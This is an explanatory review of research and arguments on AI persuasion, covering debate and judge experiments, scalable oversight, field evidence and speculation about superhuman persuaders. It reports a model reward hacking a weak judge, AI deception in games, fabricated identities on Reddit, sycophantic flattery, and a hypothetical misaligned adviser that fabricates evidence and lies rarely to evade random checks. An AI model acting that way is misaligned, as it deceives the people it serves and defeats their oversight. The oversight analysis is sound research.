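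In both experiments, judges improved when they heard two sides but not when they heard one. The final scores in the second experiment differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with about 500 judges spread over five conditions. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but 42% of those judges still chose the false statement, despite having a capable opponent to warn them about it.

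A single adviser can have a large influence on judges and still leave their overall accuracy near 50%. If he argues for the truth half the time, and everyone believes whatever he says, the judges will be right half the time. Carro and colleagues saw something like this when they used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge. After they gave it a correct belief about the subject, a single adviser lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75%. After they gave it a false belief, the adviser raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved only from 51.5% to 48%.

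A group of human judges did better than a single judge. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### When the judge is a weaker model

Researchers can vary the judge's ability more widely by using AI models instead of people, but the benefit of an opposing adviser is unreliable with these judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could have been chance. Debates may hurt judges that can't follow the arguments. The three small open models all did worse after reading them, and one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

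Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps. One model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In some runs, an equally capable critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored the judges using macro-F1, a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

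| Stronger model and judge | Problems each could solve alone | Judge's gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | None |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |

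The size of the gap does not explain these results, since the critic helped across both the widest and the narrowest gaps. It helped when it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. A second adviser gives the target something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail, which helps only if she checks it.

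A critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. So one specific objection from a capable ally may be enough for a target who can't match the persuader in a long exchange.

### Practising on the same judge

Most of these persuaders were using skills they already had. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a persuader that practised on its target thousands of times. A Gemini model was trained to solve mathematics problems and rewarded whenever a weaker, fixed model judged its answer correct. The Gemini model soon became better at mathematics than the judge.

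Rewards and accuracy rose together at first. Then accuracy fell while rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. This happened sooner when the researchers used an even weaker judge, so in this case a wider gap did make the target easier to mislead.

Adding a critic, which earned rewards by persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. The critic needed a word limit because the judge favored longer criticisms. Without a limit, the criticisms grew until the critic won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but cut short some explanations that might have helped.

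The persuader in this experiment had thousands of attempts at a judge that retained no memory of them and applied the same standards to every answer, so any trick that worked once kept working. A persuader facing one person gets far fewer attempts, and that person remembers them. Someone who has caught a friend in a lie, for example, will listen more skeptically the next time. The result applies more directly to a persuader who meets many people with similar weaknesses and can reuse whatever works.

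### Deceivers and detectors

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to fit the relation between ability and success directly. They measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then had models play games against one another and gave each model two more Elo ratings, one for deceiving or persuading and one for resisting.

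They expected these ratings to stay flat at low and high levels of general ability and to rise in a straight line in between. Below some level, a model can't play the game at all, so a slight gain in general ability doesn't help. Above a higher level, it already plays as well as anyone can. This upper limit on a player's skill doesn't necessarily limit how often the player wins.

One of the games was Mafia, in which one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and five villagers try to identify that player and vote them out before the Mafia eliminates too many villagers. More capable models were better in both roles, but an extra point of general ability helped the villagers detect deception more than it helped the Mafia player deceive.

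Success in this model depends on how capable both sides are as well as on the gap between them. Suppose, with invented slopes, that each point of general ability adds 0.5 to a player's rating as a deceiver and 0.8 to his rating as a detector, and that deceivers currently win half their games. If the deceiver gains 400 points of ability, his rating in the game rises by 200, and he wins 76% of the time. If the detectors then gain 400 points as well, their rating rises by 320, and he wins only 33% of the time, even though the gap in general ability is the same as it was at the start.

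That is less reassuring for people than it might be, because an AI system can gain 400 points in a year or two and its human targets can't. Only the first half of the example applies to them, unless other AI systems do the detecting.

Another game was a debate in front of a weaker judge. The debaters' rating stayed flat as they became more capable, while the judge's rating rose with its own ability. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because a debater always faces an opponent. They got similar results with three sets of questions, but with a fourth, neither side's ability made much difference. They also warn that two very capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would completely remove the protection the judge gets from their opposing each other.

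They then used the fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of supervisors would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that the whole chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game and 13.5% in Mafia. The debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin to pick a side.

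The ratings are a weak point in this evidence. People on Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they like better, so a model can earn a high rating by giving appealing answers without being especially intelligent. Part of the apparent effect of general ability on persuasion may arise because models that are good at appealing to voters are also good at persuading people.

### Models that persuade models

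Researchers can run far more experiments when the target is also a model, and they can vary either the persuader or the target. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the target throughout. Stronger persuaders such as DeepSeek-R1 changed its stance considerably more than weaker ones did. But after training against a model target, a persuader with only 3 billion parameters became comparable to large ones. Training had similarly made up for size with human targets.

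*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) varied the target instead. Larger models in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families were less likely to go along with a belief someone expressed to them, perhaps because they were better at comparing it with what they already knew. Size made little difference among Qwen3 models, so greater ability protected only some of these targets.

In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) tested nine fairly small models, four of them from the Qwen family, as both persuaders and targets. The best persuader consistently moved its targets, the worst hardly moved them, and the targets ranged from very resistant to very easily swayed. Roy measured the distance between a target's beliefs before and after the conversation. That kind of measure shows how far a belief moves but not in which direction, so on its own it would give the same score to a persuader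 who won someone over and one who pushed her equally far the other way.

A model is a doubtful substitute for a human target. A person can get bored, hang up or ask a relative for advice, while a model can't, and companies train most models to be agreeable. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and the reviews suggested that the target model's positions shifted in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But they don't show that a person's views would have shifted as far. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models against one another in several realistic settings and found no clear ranking at persuasion, because each model's performance varied considerably between settings.

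## Persuasion by AI outside the laboratory

In 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations with paid participants. Campaigns, advertisers and foreign intelligence services can use much the same systems on the public, but observers looking for comparable influence have found few signs of it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, first examines that year's US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost heavily. Polls in key races also underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by AI advertising should have helped Republicans beat their polls. A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and only 10–20%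 of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation's content spreads among real audiences. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operations had ChatGPT write replies.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The most impressive experiments tested conversation, but an AI-generated advertisement cannot answer a voter's objections. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones.

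The reply rate is more informative. If a campaign texts a million voters and gets that response, 17,000 reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 stay for an hour. If the chatbot changed the votes of one in five of those who stayed, which would be a remarkable success, the campaign would gain at most 680 votes, or 0.07% of its list. Polls that were wrong by four points could not detect that gain. We would therefore expect to see no swing whether the chatbot was brilliant or poor.

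Linch and Simon start from much the same facts. Linch sets out four levels of persuasive ability: the median human, the median professional, the best humans and the superhuman. He puts current AI between the first two. He accepts that AI systems outperform humans in the experiments but gives more weight to how little influence he sees elsewhere, though he allows that the experiments may understate what the models can do. Simon thinks the models are already good persuaders, and that the hard part is getting someone's attention and then changing a view she already holds.

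Part of this disagreement arises because Linch uses "persuasion" more broadly, to include capturing attention. But the two views also lead to different expectations about better models. If getting attention is a skill, better models might learn it. If the main obstacle is that people have little time and many demands on it, that would limit better models too, and Simon expects such bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future.

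### Getting people to listen

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide political persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

Their own experiments compared chatbots with material that campaigners use. In the first, some of the 5,198 participants talked to a chatbot that argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 and the video by 0.35, and after five weeks the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment used a newer model and ordinary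 campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot again had no advantage.

These chatbots may have been less persuasive than they could have been. The researchers told them to listen, sympathise and build rapport, and in the median conversation of the first experiment the chatbot wrote 258 words in total. The AI systems that later beat the debaters used many facts in their replies and wrote more than that in a single message.

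After including the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But a campaign that wants to reach ten times as many voters can't simply buy ten times as many chatbot conversations, as it can with advertising. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but could become one as more people use them.

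The amount of AI persuasion people encounter probably varies much more than how persuasive it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models spend about seven minutes urging them to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

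The second experiment compared eight strategies, including emotional appeals, asking for small commitments first, and helping people plan when and how they would act. The gains ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so the best strategy was about one and a half times as effective as the worst. The difference in reach between a paid experiment and the texting campaign was much larger, almost sixtyfold, because an experiment reaches nearly everyone in it and only 1.7% of the campaign's list replied. Even if the campaign's chatbot had persuaded every voter who replied, it would have moved only that 1.7%, and moving more would have required a first message that more people answered.

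The petition experiments also give a reason to doubt that studies of opinion can predict behaviour. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who did not. One experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the other only eight strategies, so they could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures. Still, a campaign might use AI to get its supporters to vote without changing anyone's opinion, and an observer who looked only at opinions would miss this.

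### Rivals, trust and private conversations

Persuasion can also be common without changing an election's result. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes David Rand, who helped build a chatbot to persuade Harris supporters to back Trump, and vice versa, before the 2024 election. Rand said that conversations of about six minutes had effects "maybe three to four times bigger" than those of a standard political advertisement. If both parties used such a chatbot equally well, each could change many minds without changing the vote totals.

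This would fit the field experiments in which canvassers had almost no effect in general elections, where voters hear from both sides. It fits the 2026 advertisements less well because one party did nearly all the AI spending, though the other party's ordinary advertising may have offset it.

Trust may explain more. Tadepalli points out that participants in experiments trust the AI by default, whereas people start with no trust in a text from an unknown number or a post from a new account.

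Experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino et al., 2026) suggest that a bot may lose an advantage when it poses as a person. An AI tried to change participants' minds, and those who were told it was human argued back more. Those who knew it was an AI thought it could not be persuaded, so they saw little point in arguing and didn't strengthen their own position by finding reasons for it. The AI's advantage disappeared when its message was one-way, as most social media posts are.

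Chen and colleagues found no such advantage. Their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI, both immediately and five weeks later. The effect Tomaino describes may depend on the subject or on how much participants feel like arguing. It is too uncertain to explain much of the gap between laboratory and field.

AI may still be influencing people where no one is measuring it. Voters now ask chatbots about candidates without being prompted by a campaign. Marketplace describes a man running for the board of the Denver area's transport district who found that chatbots had no information about the contest. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that chatbots would use them. Data on advertising or canvassing would not show that a voter had asked a chatbot whom to choose.

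Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) argues that chatbots' influence on voters is especially hard to police because only the user sees the conversation. When a campaign runs a dishonest advertisement, journalists can find it and complain. But this privacy shows only that influence could go unseen, and much of what voters learn from chatbots may be accurate information they wanted. A large effect in one party's favour would also probably show in the election results.

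A campaign could separate several of these explanations with one experiment. It would text a random sample of its list, then randomly assign the people who replied to either a persuasive conversation with a chatbot or a chat about something unrelated. A survey a month later would compare the two groups. If the persuasive chatbot persuaded people as much as it does in the laboratory, getting people's attention would be the main problem. If it persuaded them much less, paid volunteers must be easier to persuade than other people who are willing to talk.

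The campaign could repeat this both where its opponents were also texting and where they weren't, which would show how much rival messages matter. To test the effect of trust, it could have the chatbot answer practical questions for some weeks before asking for anything. Private conversations are harder to study. Volunteers could share their chat records and report how their views changed, but people who consult chatbots about politics differ from people who don't. An AI company could answer the question by randomly varying its chatbot's political answers, but it would then be experimenting on an election.

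### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Users mark a reply with a symbol called a delta if it changes their mind, even partly. The researchers used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments, and the forum's members did not know that they were talking to AI or taking part in a study.

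According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users in changing minds. OpenAI had earlier placed the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile, but it did so by asking contractors to rate written arguments. Chen and colleagues warn that such ratings rarely match how much an argument persuades people.

The accounts invented identities to suit the argument. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Nobody on an anonymous forum can check such claims, and most people would feel cruel asking. The deception may therefore have added a lot to the AI's success, but the ranking does not show how much.

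The forum's moderators complained that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and had deceived them about painful subjects. The researchers replied that the test was realistic only if participants did not know about it, and that they had read each comment before posting it. After the public reaction, they agreed not to publish, so the results have not been peer reviewed. This is a good reason to treat the 98th percentile figure with caution. Linch thinks the study is unethical but more realistic for that reason, since anyone who uses AI to cause serious harm will also lie and will not ask for consent.

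The experiment shows that AI can change minds outside the laboratory, but the AI did not have to win people's attention first. People come to r/ChangeMyView to read arguments against their own opinions, and many hope to find a good one. The AI could rank high among users there and still fail to persuade most of the people it replied to, and its rank is weak evidence that it could persuade a voter who deletes texts from strangers.

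An AI using false identities failed to persuade someone who had not invited strangers to argue. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that a test agent, an AI system that can take actions on its own, had used these identities to press a software maintainer, who refused. One refusal can't show how often such pressure works.

### Fraud

Fraudsters have strong reasons to use AI and are not bound by the ethics rules that limit experiments. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call and saw the officer and several colleagues, all of them AI-generated fakes. He then transferred about $25 million. The police believed that the criminals had prepared the videos in advance, so the AI supplied familiar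 faces and voices rather than a clever argument. The Indiana students who typed in their passwords for a supposed friend also trusted a false identity, though with much less at stake.

A small experiment gives some idea of what AI could do in a long conversation. VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* describes a simulation of "pig butchering", a fraud in which criminals spend weeks or months befriending or courting someone before suggesting an investment. For a week, 22 people texted with two strangers, one a human playing the scammer and the other a chatbot pretending to be human. When the strangers asked them to download an app, 46% (ten people) agreed to the chatbot's request and 18% (four people) to the human's. Participants also sent about 80% of their messages to the chatbot and said they trusted it more.

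The chatbot apparently did better by patiently keeping up the conversation, remembering details and showing interest. This supports the idea that trust takes time and suggests that AI may be good at earning it. But sending a new acquaintance one's savings is a much bigger step than downloading an app for him, and with so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than the one measured.

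Official figures do not measure how much fraud involves AI. People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, including about $6.6 billion from investment fraud, but these totals combine frauds with and without AI. Victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages they received, and many never report the crime. The upward trend in losses is not a reliable measure either, because reported losses had already risen by about half between 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

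Even if AI did cause a rise, that might not mean AI is more persuasive than human fraudsters. In the scam letter example, the plausible letter became the more profitable one once replies were cheap to handle. A fraudster who switched to it because a chatbot had cut his costs would find 60% more victims, even though neither letter had become more convincing.

### Delusions after long conversations

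The largest changes of belief attributed to chatbots happened when, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to persuade the users. In 2025 the *New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept assuring him it was. He stopped believing this after he described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

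Such cases seem to be rare as a share of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. The estimate does not measure how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Some people in any group that large will be psychotic or manic, and some may talk to a chatbot more because they are unwell. The company was also judging from text alone. Different people may show signs in different weeks, so the number affected over a year could be higher.

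To test whether heavy chatbot use can make delusions worse, researchers would need to follow a large group of people from before they began using chatbots heavily and compare them with similar people who did not. Without that comparison, the best evidence is individual case histories. These are open to the same objection as the famous frauds, because people rarely write about someone who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours and came to no harm.

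A likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often give high ratings to replies that please them. The model could therefore have encouraged Brooks to believe in his mathematics without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

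A sycophantic chatbot may not be deceiving anyone if deception requires a purpose, though constant praise can mislead a person's judgement. Brooks's case also has little to do with reliability in the demanding sense, because nobody chose him as a target or chose what he would come to believe. He hoped he had found something important, and ChatGPT encouraged that hope. A persuader with a particular result in mind would have to steer such hopes towards it, which is harder than agreeing with whatever the target says. But it would start with a person willing to talk to it for hours every day, which the texting campaign never had.

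## Arguments about a persuader far above human ability

A system far more capable than ChatGPT might have both the attention of a user like Allan Brooks and a plan for what he should believe. Nobody has observed such a system, so people can only argue about what it could do from analogies, extreme human cases and general reasoning about minds.

They also mean different things by superhuman persuasion. The LessWrong essay that compared a text-only persuader to a chess program with half its pieces sorts the possibilities into five levels, the fourth of which has two parts:

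| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Persuade less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealership |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, who got followers to devote their lives to a cause |
| 4a. Charismatic leader at scale | Do the same with very many people, fitting the appeal to each one |
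| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Complete control | Make a person do anything his body is capable of |

According to the essay, it would be surprising if anything above 4a were possible. Today's systems are probably around level 2. In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark (2026) filed the AI victory over debaters and canvassers under "Superpersuasion", but no experiment has tested whether an AI can get people to devote their lives to something.

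### Manipulation as a skill that intelligence can buy

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes social manipulation among the skills a superintelligent system could acquire. A system that lacked this skill at first could develop it later if it were good enough at improving itself, then use it to recruit human helpers or persuade people to release it from confinement.

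This makes level 3 plausible, since some people have reached it and nothing suggests that their talent was beyond explanation. It is less clear that a system could improve at persuasion as quickly as at engineering or mathematics. A program can check a proof in seconds, but testing whether a speech changes minds requires giving it to people and seeing what they do. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on conversations that had persuaded people, persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter of a point.

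Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the AI-box game, thinks people are too quick to call a feat impossible because they can't see how anyone would do it. His favourite examples come from computer security. In 2023 Ben Nassi and colleagues recovered a secret key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub. The phone's calculations slightly changed the brightness of the light. Most people would have said this could not work. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to study the human brain in the same way, as a system whose parts behave in ways nobody intended, and to find ways to influence it that don't look like persuasion at all.

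His examples are a good reason not to be certain that levels 4b and 5 are impossible, but they are much weaker evidence that either is likely. People remember the clever attacks that worked and forget the ones that failed. Security researchers can also try an attack on several copies of a phone and restart each one after a failure, while a persuader cannot make a suspicious person forget a failed attempt.

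Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told CNN that a system much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned how from people, according to The Conversation. He added that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

The first of these claims has some support. Meta built an AI called Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and conquest, and said it would be largely honest. According to The Conversation, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Cicero had learned partly from human games, in which players often break such promises. But Diplomacy players have to expect betrayal, so Cicero's success is weak evidence about people who have no reason to expect it.

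Hinton's second claim is about control, which is much broader than persuasion. People control sheep with fences and dogs rather than by persuading them, so the fact that sheep don't control people doesn't show that people could persuade sheep. Hinton himself has named an exception, a baby that controls its mother, which it can do because she cares about it. His argument is a reason to worry about living alongside something much more intelligent, but it doesn't show how persuasive that thing would be.

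### Adding up the best human persuaders

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about how AI might overtake people, includes a superpersuasive AI. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he and his co-authors debated whether to include it and "weakly" predicted that it was possible. He argues that a superintelligence could at least combine the skills of different people, such as Bill Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Steve Jobs's ability to inspire, and that this alone would take it beyond any one of them.

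He also sees no reason why the best human should be close to the limit. Usain Bolt was the fastest runner because someone among billions of people has to be at the far end of the bell curve. The ultimate speed limit, the speed of light, is more than ten million times as fast as he ran. If the limit were 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach almost exactly that speed, and none would stand out. Alexander thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of charisma were at Clinton's level.

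The British policy experiments give a rough idea of how persuasive the most talented humans could be. Random laypeople shifted their targets by 4.7 points on average, and the standard deviation within a group of persuaders was typically about 0.7 points. If that applies to laypeople too, a one-in-a-billion persuader, about six standard deviations above average, would shift targets by about 8.9 points. The AI beat the laypeople by 8.2 points, which would put it almost twelve standard deviations above their average.

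So Alexander seems to be right that human persuaders are not at the limit, at least in short text conversations. Their results were close together, as those of his 15-mile-an-hour athletes would be, but probably because they all read and type at human speed. However, the same result weakens the inference that a persuader far above human ability would almost certainly succeed, because this one was far outside the human range and still left about half of its initial opponents unconverted.

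A system that combined the talents of many persuaders could win over more people if different people fall for different persuaders. Suppose there are 20 great persuaders, each of whom could win over 5% of the public. If they all appeal to the same gullible people, the system would still win over only 5%. If each person's response to one persuader is independent of her response to the others, about 64% of the public would fall for at least one of the 20. If no two persuaders appeal to the same person, the system could win over everyone.

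In the last two cases, the system would also have to work out which style suits each person, and OpenAI's o3 was poor at that kind of task. Trying all 20 styles in turn would be risky, because someone who has just rejected the system posing as a prophet will probably be suspicious if it then tries flattery.

The careers of charismatic leaders are also doubtful evidence of what talent can achieve, because they depended so much on circumstances. Grigori Rasputin gained his influence over the Russian royal family largely because the Tsarina believed he could heal her haemophiliac son. Others at court saw what was happening, and some of them murdered him. Napoleon won power twice, but the second time he relied on soldiers who had already served under him. If circumstances matter this much, most people with Rasputin's talent would remain obscure.

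An AI could get around this by backing many human leaders at once and concentrating on those doing well. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin waited for the First World War. This would be a plausible route to level 4a, although the AI could not choose in advance which leader would succeed or when.

### Inputs that make a brain misfire

Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. They call such pictures adversarial examples. If the brain is also a network that turns inputs into outputs, there might be pictures, sounds or sentences whose effect on a person's actions has nothing to do with their meaning. This is the main argument for levels 4b and 5.

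Artificial neural networks and human brains do share some weaknesses. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues altered photographs so that an artificial network would mistake them for something else, such as a cat. When they asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered to make the network see a cat more often than chance. The effect was a slight bias in a forced choice, and the participants did not actually mistake a vase for a cat.

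An ordinary screen has also had a much stronger effect on the brain. In 1997 a Japanese television station broadcast an episode of *Pokémon* with rapidly flashing red and blue lights, and ambulances took nearly 700 viewers to hospital, some of them with seizures. The lights did this without persuading anyone of anything, but they affected only a small share of the audience, and a seizure is a breakdown of normal brain activity. Getting someone to walk across a room and unlock a door is probably much harder, because many parts of the brain would have to keep working together.

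To make an adversarial example, researchers usually need either a copy of the network's internal settings or the chance to test many inputs on it. Nobody can copy a living brain in that detail. An attacker could practise on other people or on a simulation, but this would help only if what worked on them also worked on the target. It might not, because minds that seem alike from the outside might work differently inside, just as a Windows computer and a Linux computer can show the same picture on their screens but be vulnerable to different attacks.

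### An adviser who is usually right

A persuader whose target already has good reason to believe it may not need secret inputs or unusual charm. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician whose AI system has a long record of good advice. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI now aims to convince her that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her.

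The AI tells her so in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent a lot, a think tank publishes graphs showing that his foreign policy advice was poor, and angry emails arrive from constituents. The AI fabricated or amplified much of this. When she asks for evidence on the other side, it shows her the weakest counterarguments available. The AI delivers the lie in the same way as hundreds of true and useful statements, so she has no particular reason to doubt it.

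A careful person in her position might still decide not to check. Suppose the AI is right 99 times in 100, checking a claim takes $1,000 of staff time, and acting on a false claim costs $20,000 on average. An unchecked claim costs her an average of $200, so checking one would lose her $800 on average. She should check only if a false claim would cost her more than $100,000. Wrongly dismissing a trusted adviser might well cost her that much, so the AI would do better to build its case from many small claims that each seem too minor to check.

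Checking claims at random would probably catch an AI that lies often, but not one that lies rarely. If a person checks 5% of an AI's claims, and a check always exposes a lie, the AI has a 99.4% chance of being caught if it tells 100 lies but only a 5% chance if it tells one.

She could also check whether several sources agree, but this helps only if they are independent. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and that each report against him is three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would raise her estimate to 88%. If all six come from the same AI, they count as one report, and her estimate should rise only to about 3%. Agreement among Greenspan's friends about Madoff was similarly weak evidence if they were all relying on one another.

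This is the best argument that a wider gap makes manipulation easier. The more an adviser knows, the harder its advice is to check and the more a target loses by ignoring it. The politician may also have rivals who act on their AI's advice immediately, so she would fall behind if she checked everything.

An adviser that depends on its reputation also has to protect it. If the AI must be right 99% of the time to keep a person's trust, it can deceive them in at most one case in a hundred, though it can choose the most important one. It can also only get them to do things they would do on good advice. The essay predicts that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a loyal colleague, but could not get them to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. Measured by the size of the change, this is level 2 or 3. If millions of people relied on the same system, the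 manipulation could reach level 4a without exceptional rhetorical skill.

The obvious objection is that somebody would tell her the truth, perhaps the adviser himself, defending his record. The essay answers that she would weigh that one argument against the many she had already accepted. It points out that tobacco executives maintained for years that smoking was safe, though many people tried to correct them. A rival AI might expose the lie, but only if it wanted to and was in a position to notice.

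Much therefore depends on how the politician's office is organised. The essay deliberately assumes bad conditions, in which the AI tries hard to deceive her, other AIs help it, and nobody has taken precautions. It suggests having competing systems catch each other's lies, and preventing copies of one system from coordinating through a large shared memory. In the experiments, judges did better after hearing two opposed advisers, which supports the first suggestion as long as the rival is honest and the judge can follow its arguments.

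### Requests that no words could win

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bryan Caplan said that no ten words could make him kill himself. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed. Wiblin had just said that there are limits to manipulation, however intelligent the manipulator, although nobody knows exactly where they are.

Caplan cannot have considered every possible message, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, far more than anyone could read. But the number of sequences is not evidence that any of them would work, because a person might resist all of them.

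A better reply is that people have killed themselves after being persuaded over a long period. In 1997, 38 followers of Marshall Applewhite died with him in California because they believed that a spacecraft would take them to a better existence. Some had belonged to his group, Heaven's Gate, for about twenty years. They did not think they were destroying themselves, so Applewhite did not have to overcome their wish to live, as Caplan imagines a persuader would. But they were a tiny minority of the people who had heard his message, and they had lived largely apart from anyone who might have talked them out of it.

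Caplan's example is therefore good evidence against level 5, at which a persuader could get anyone to do anything. It has little bearing on level 3, since Applewhite needed years, a willing group and a false belief that made death look attractive.

Someone who is confident that he can always say no may also be wrong about what the persuader wants from him. Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who concludes that talking to a superintelligence is perfectly safe because nothing it says could change his mind. If the superintelligence mainly wanted him to keep talking without taking precautions, it would already have succeeded, and he would feel proud of his independence.

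### The genius and the cat

In a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was vastly more intelligent than the cat, but even if he had spent his whole career studying cat behaviour, he could not have talked it into the carrier against its will.

A cat cannot be talked into a carrier because it does not understand English, but its owner can leave the carrier open for a week with food inside until the cat walks in. This works because the owner understands something about cats and controls what the cat finds at home. A persuader who could send only text would not have that control over people, but it would have more ways to influence them, because people can understand promises, fear distant events and care about strangers. However, people can also warn one another about the tricks used on them.

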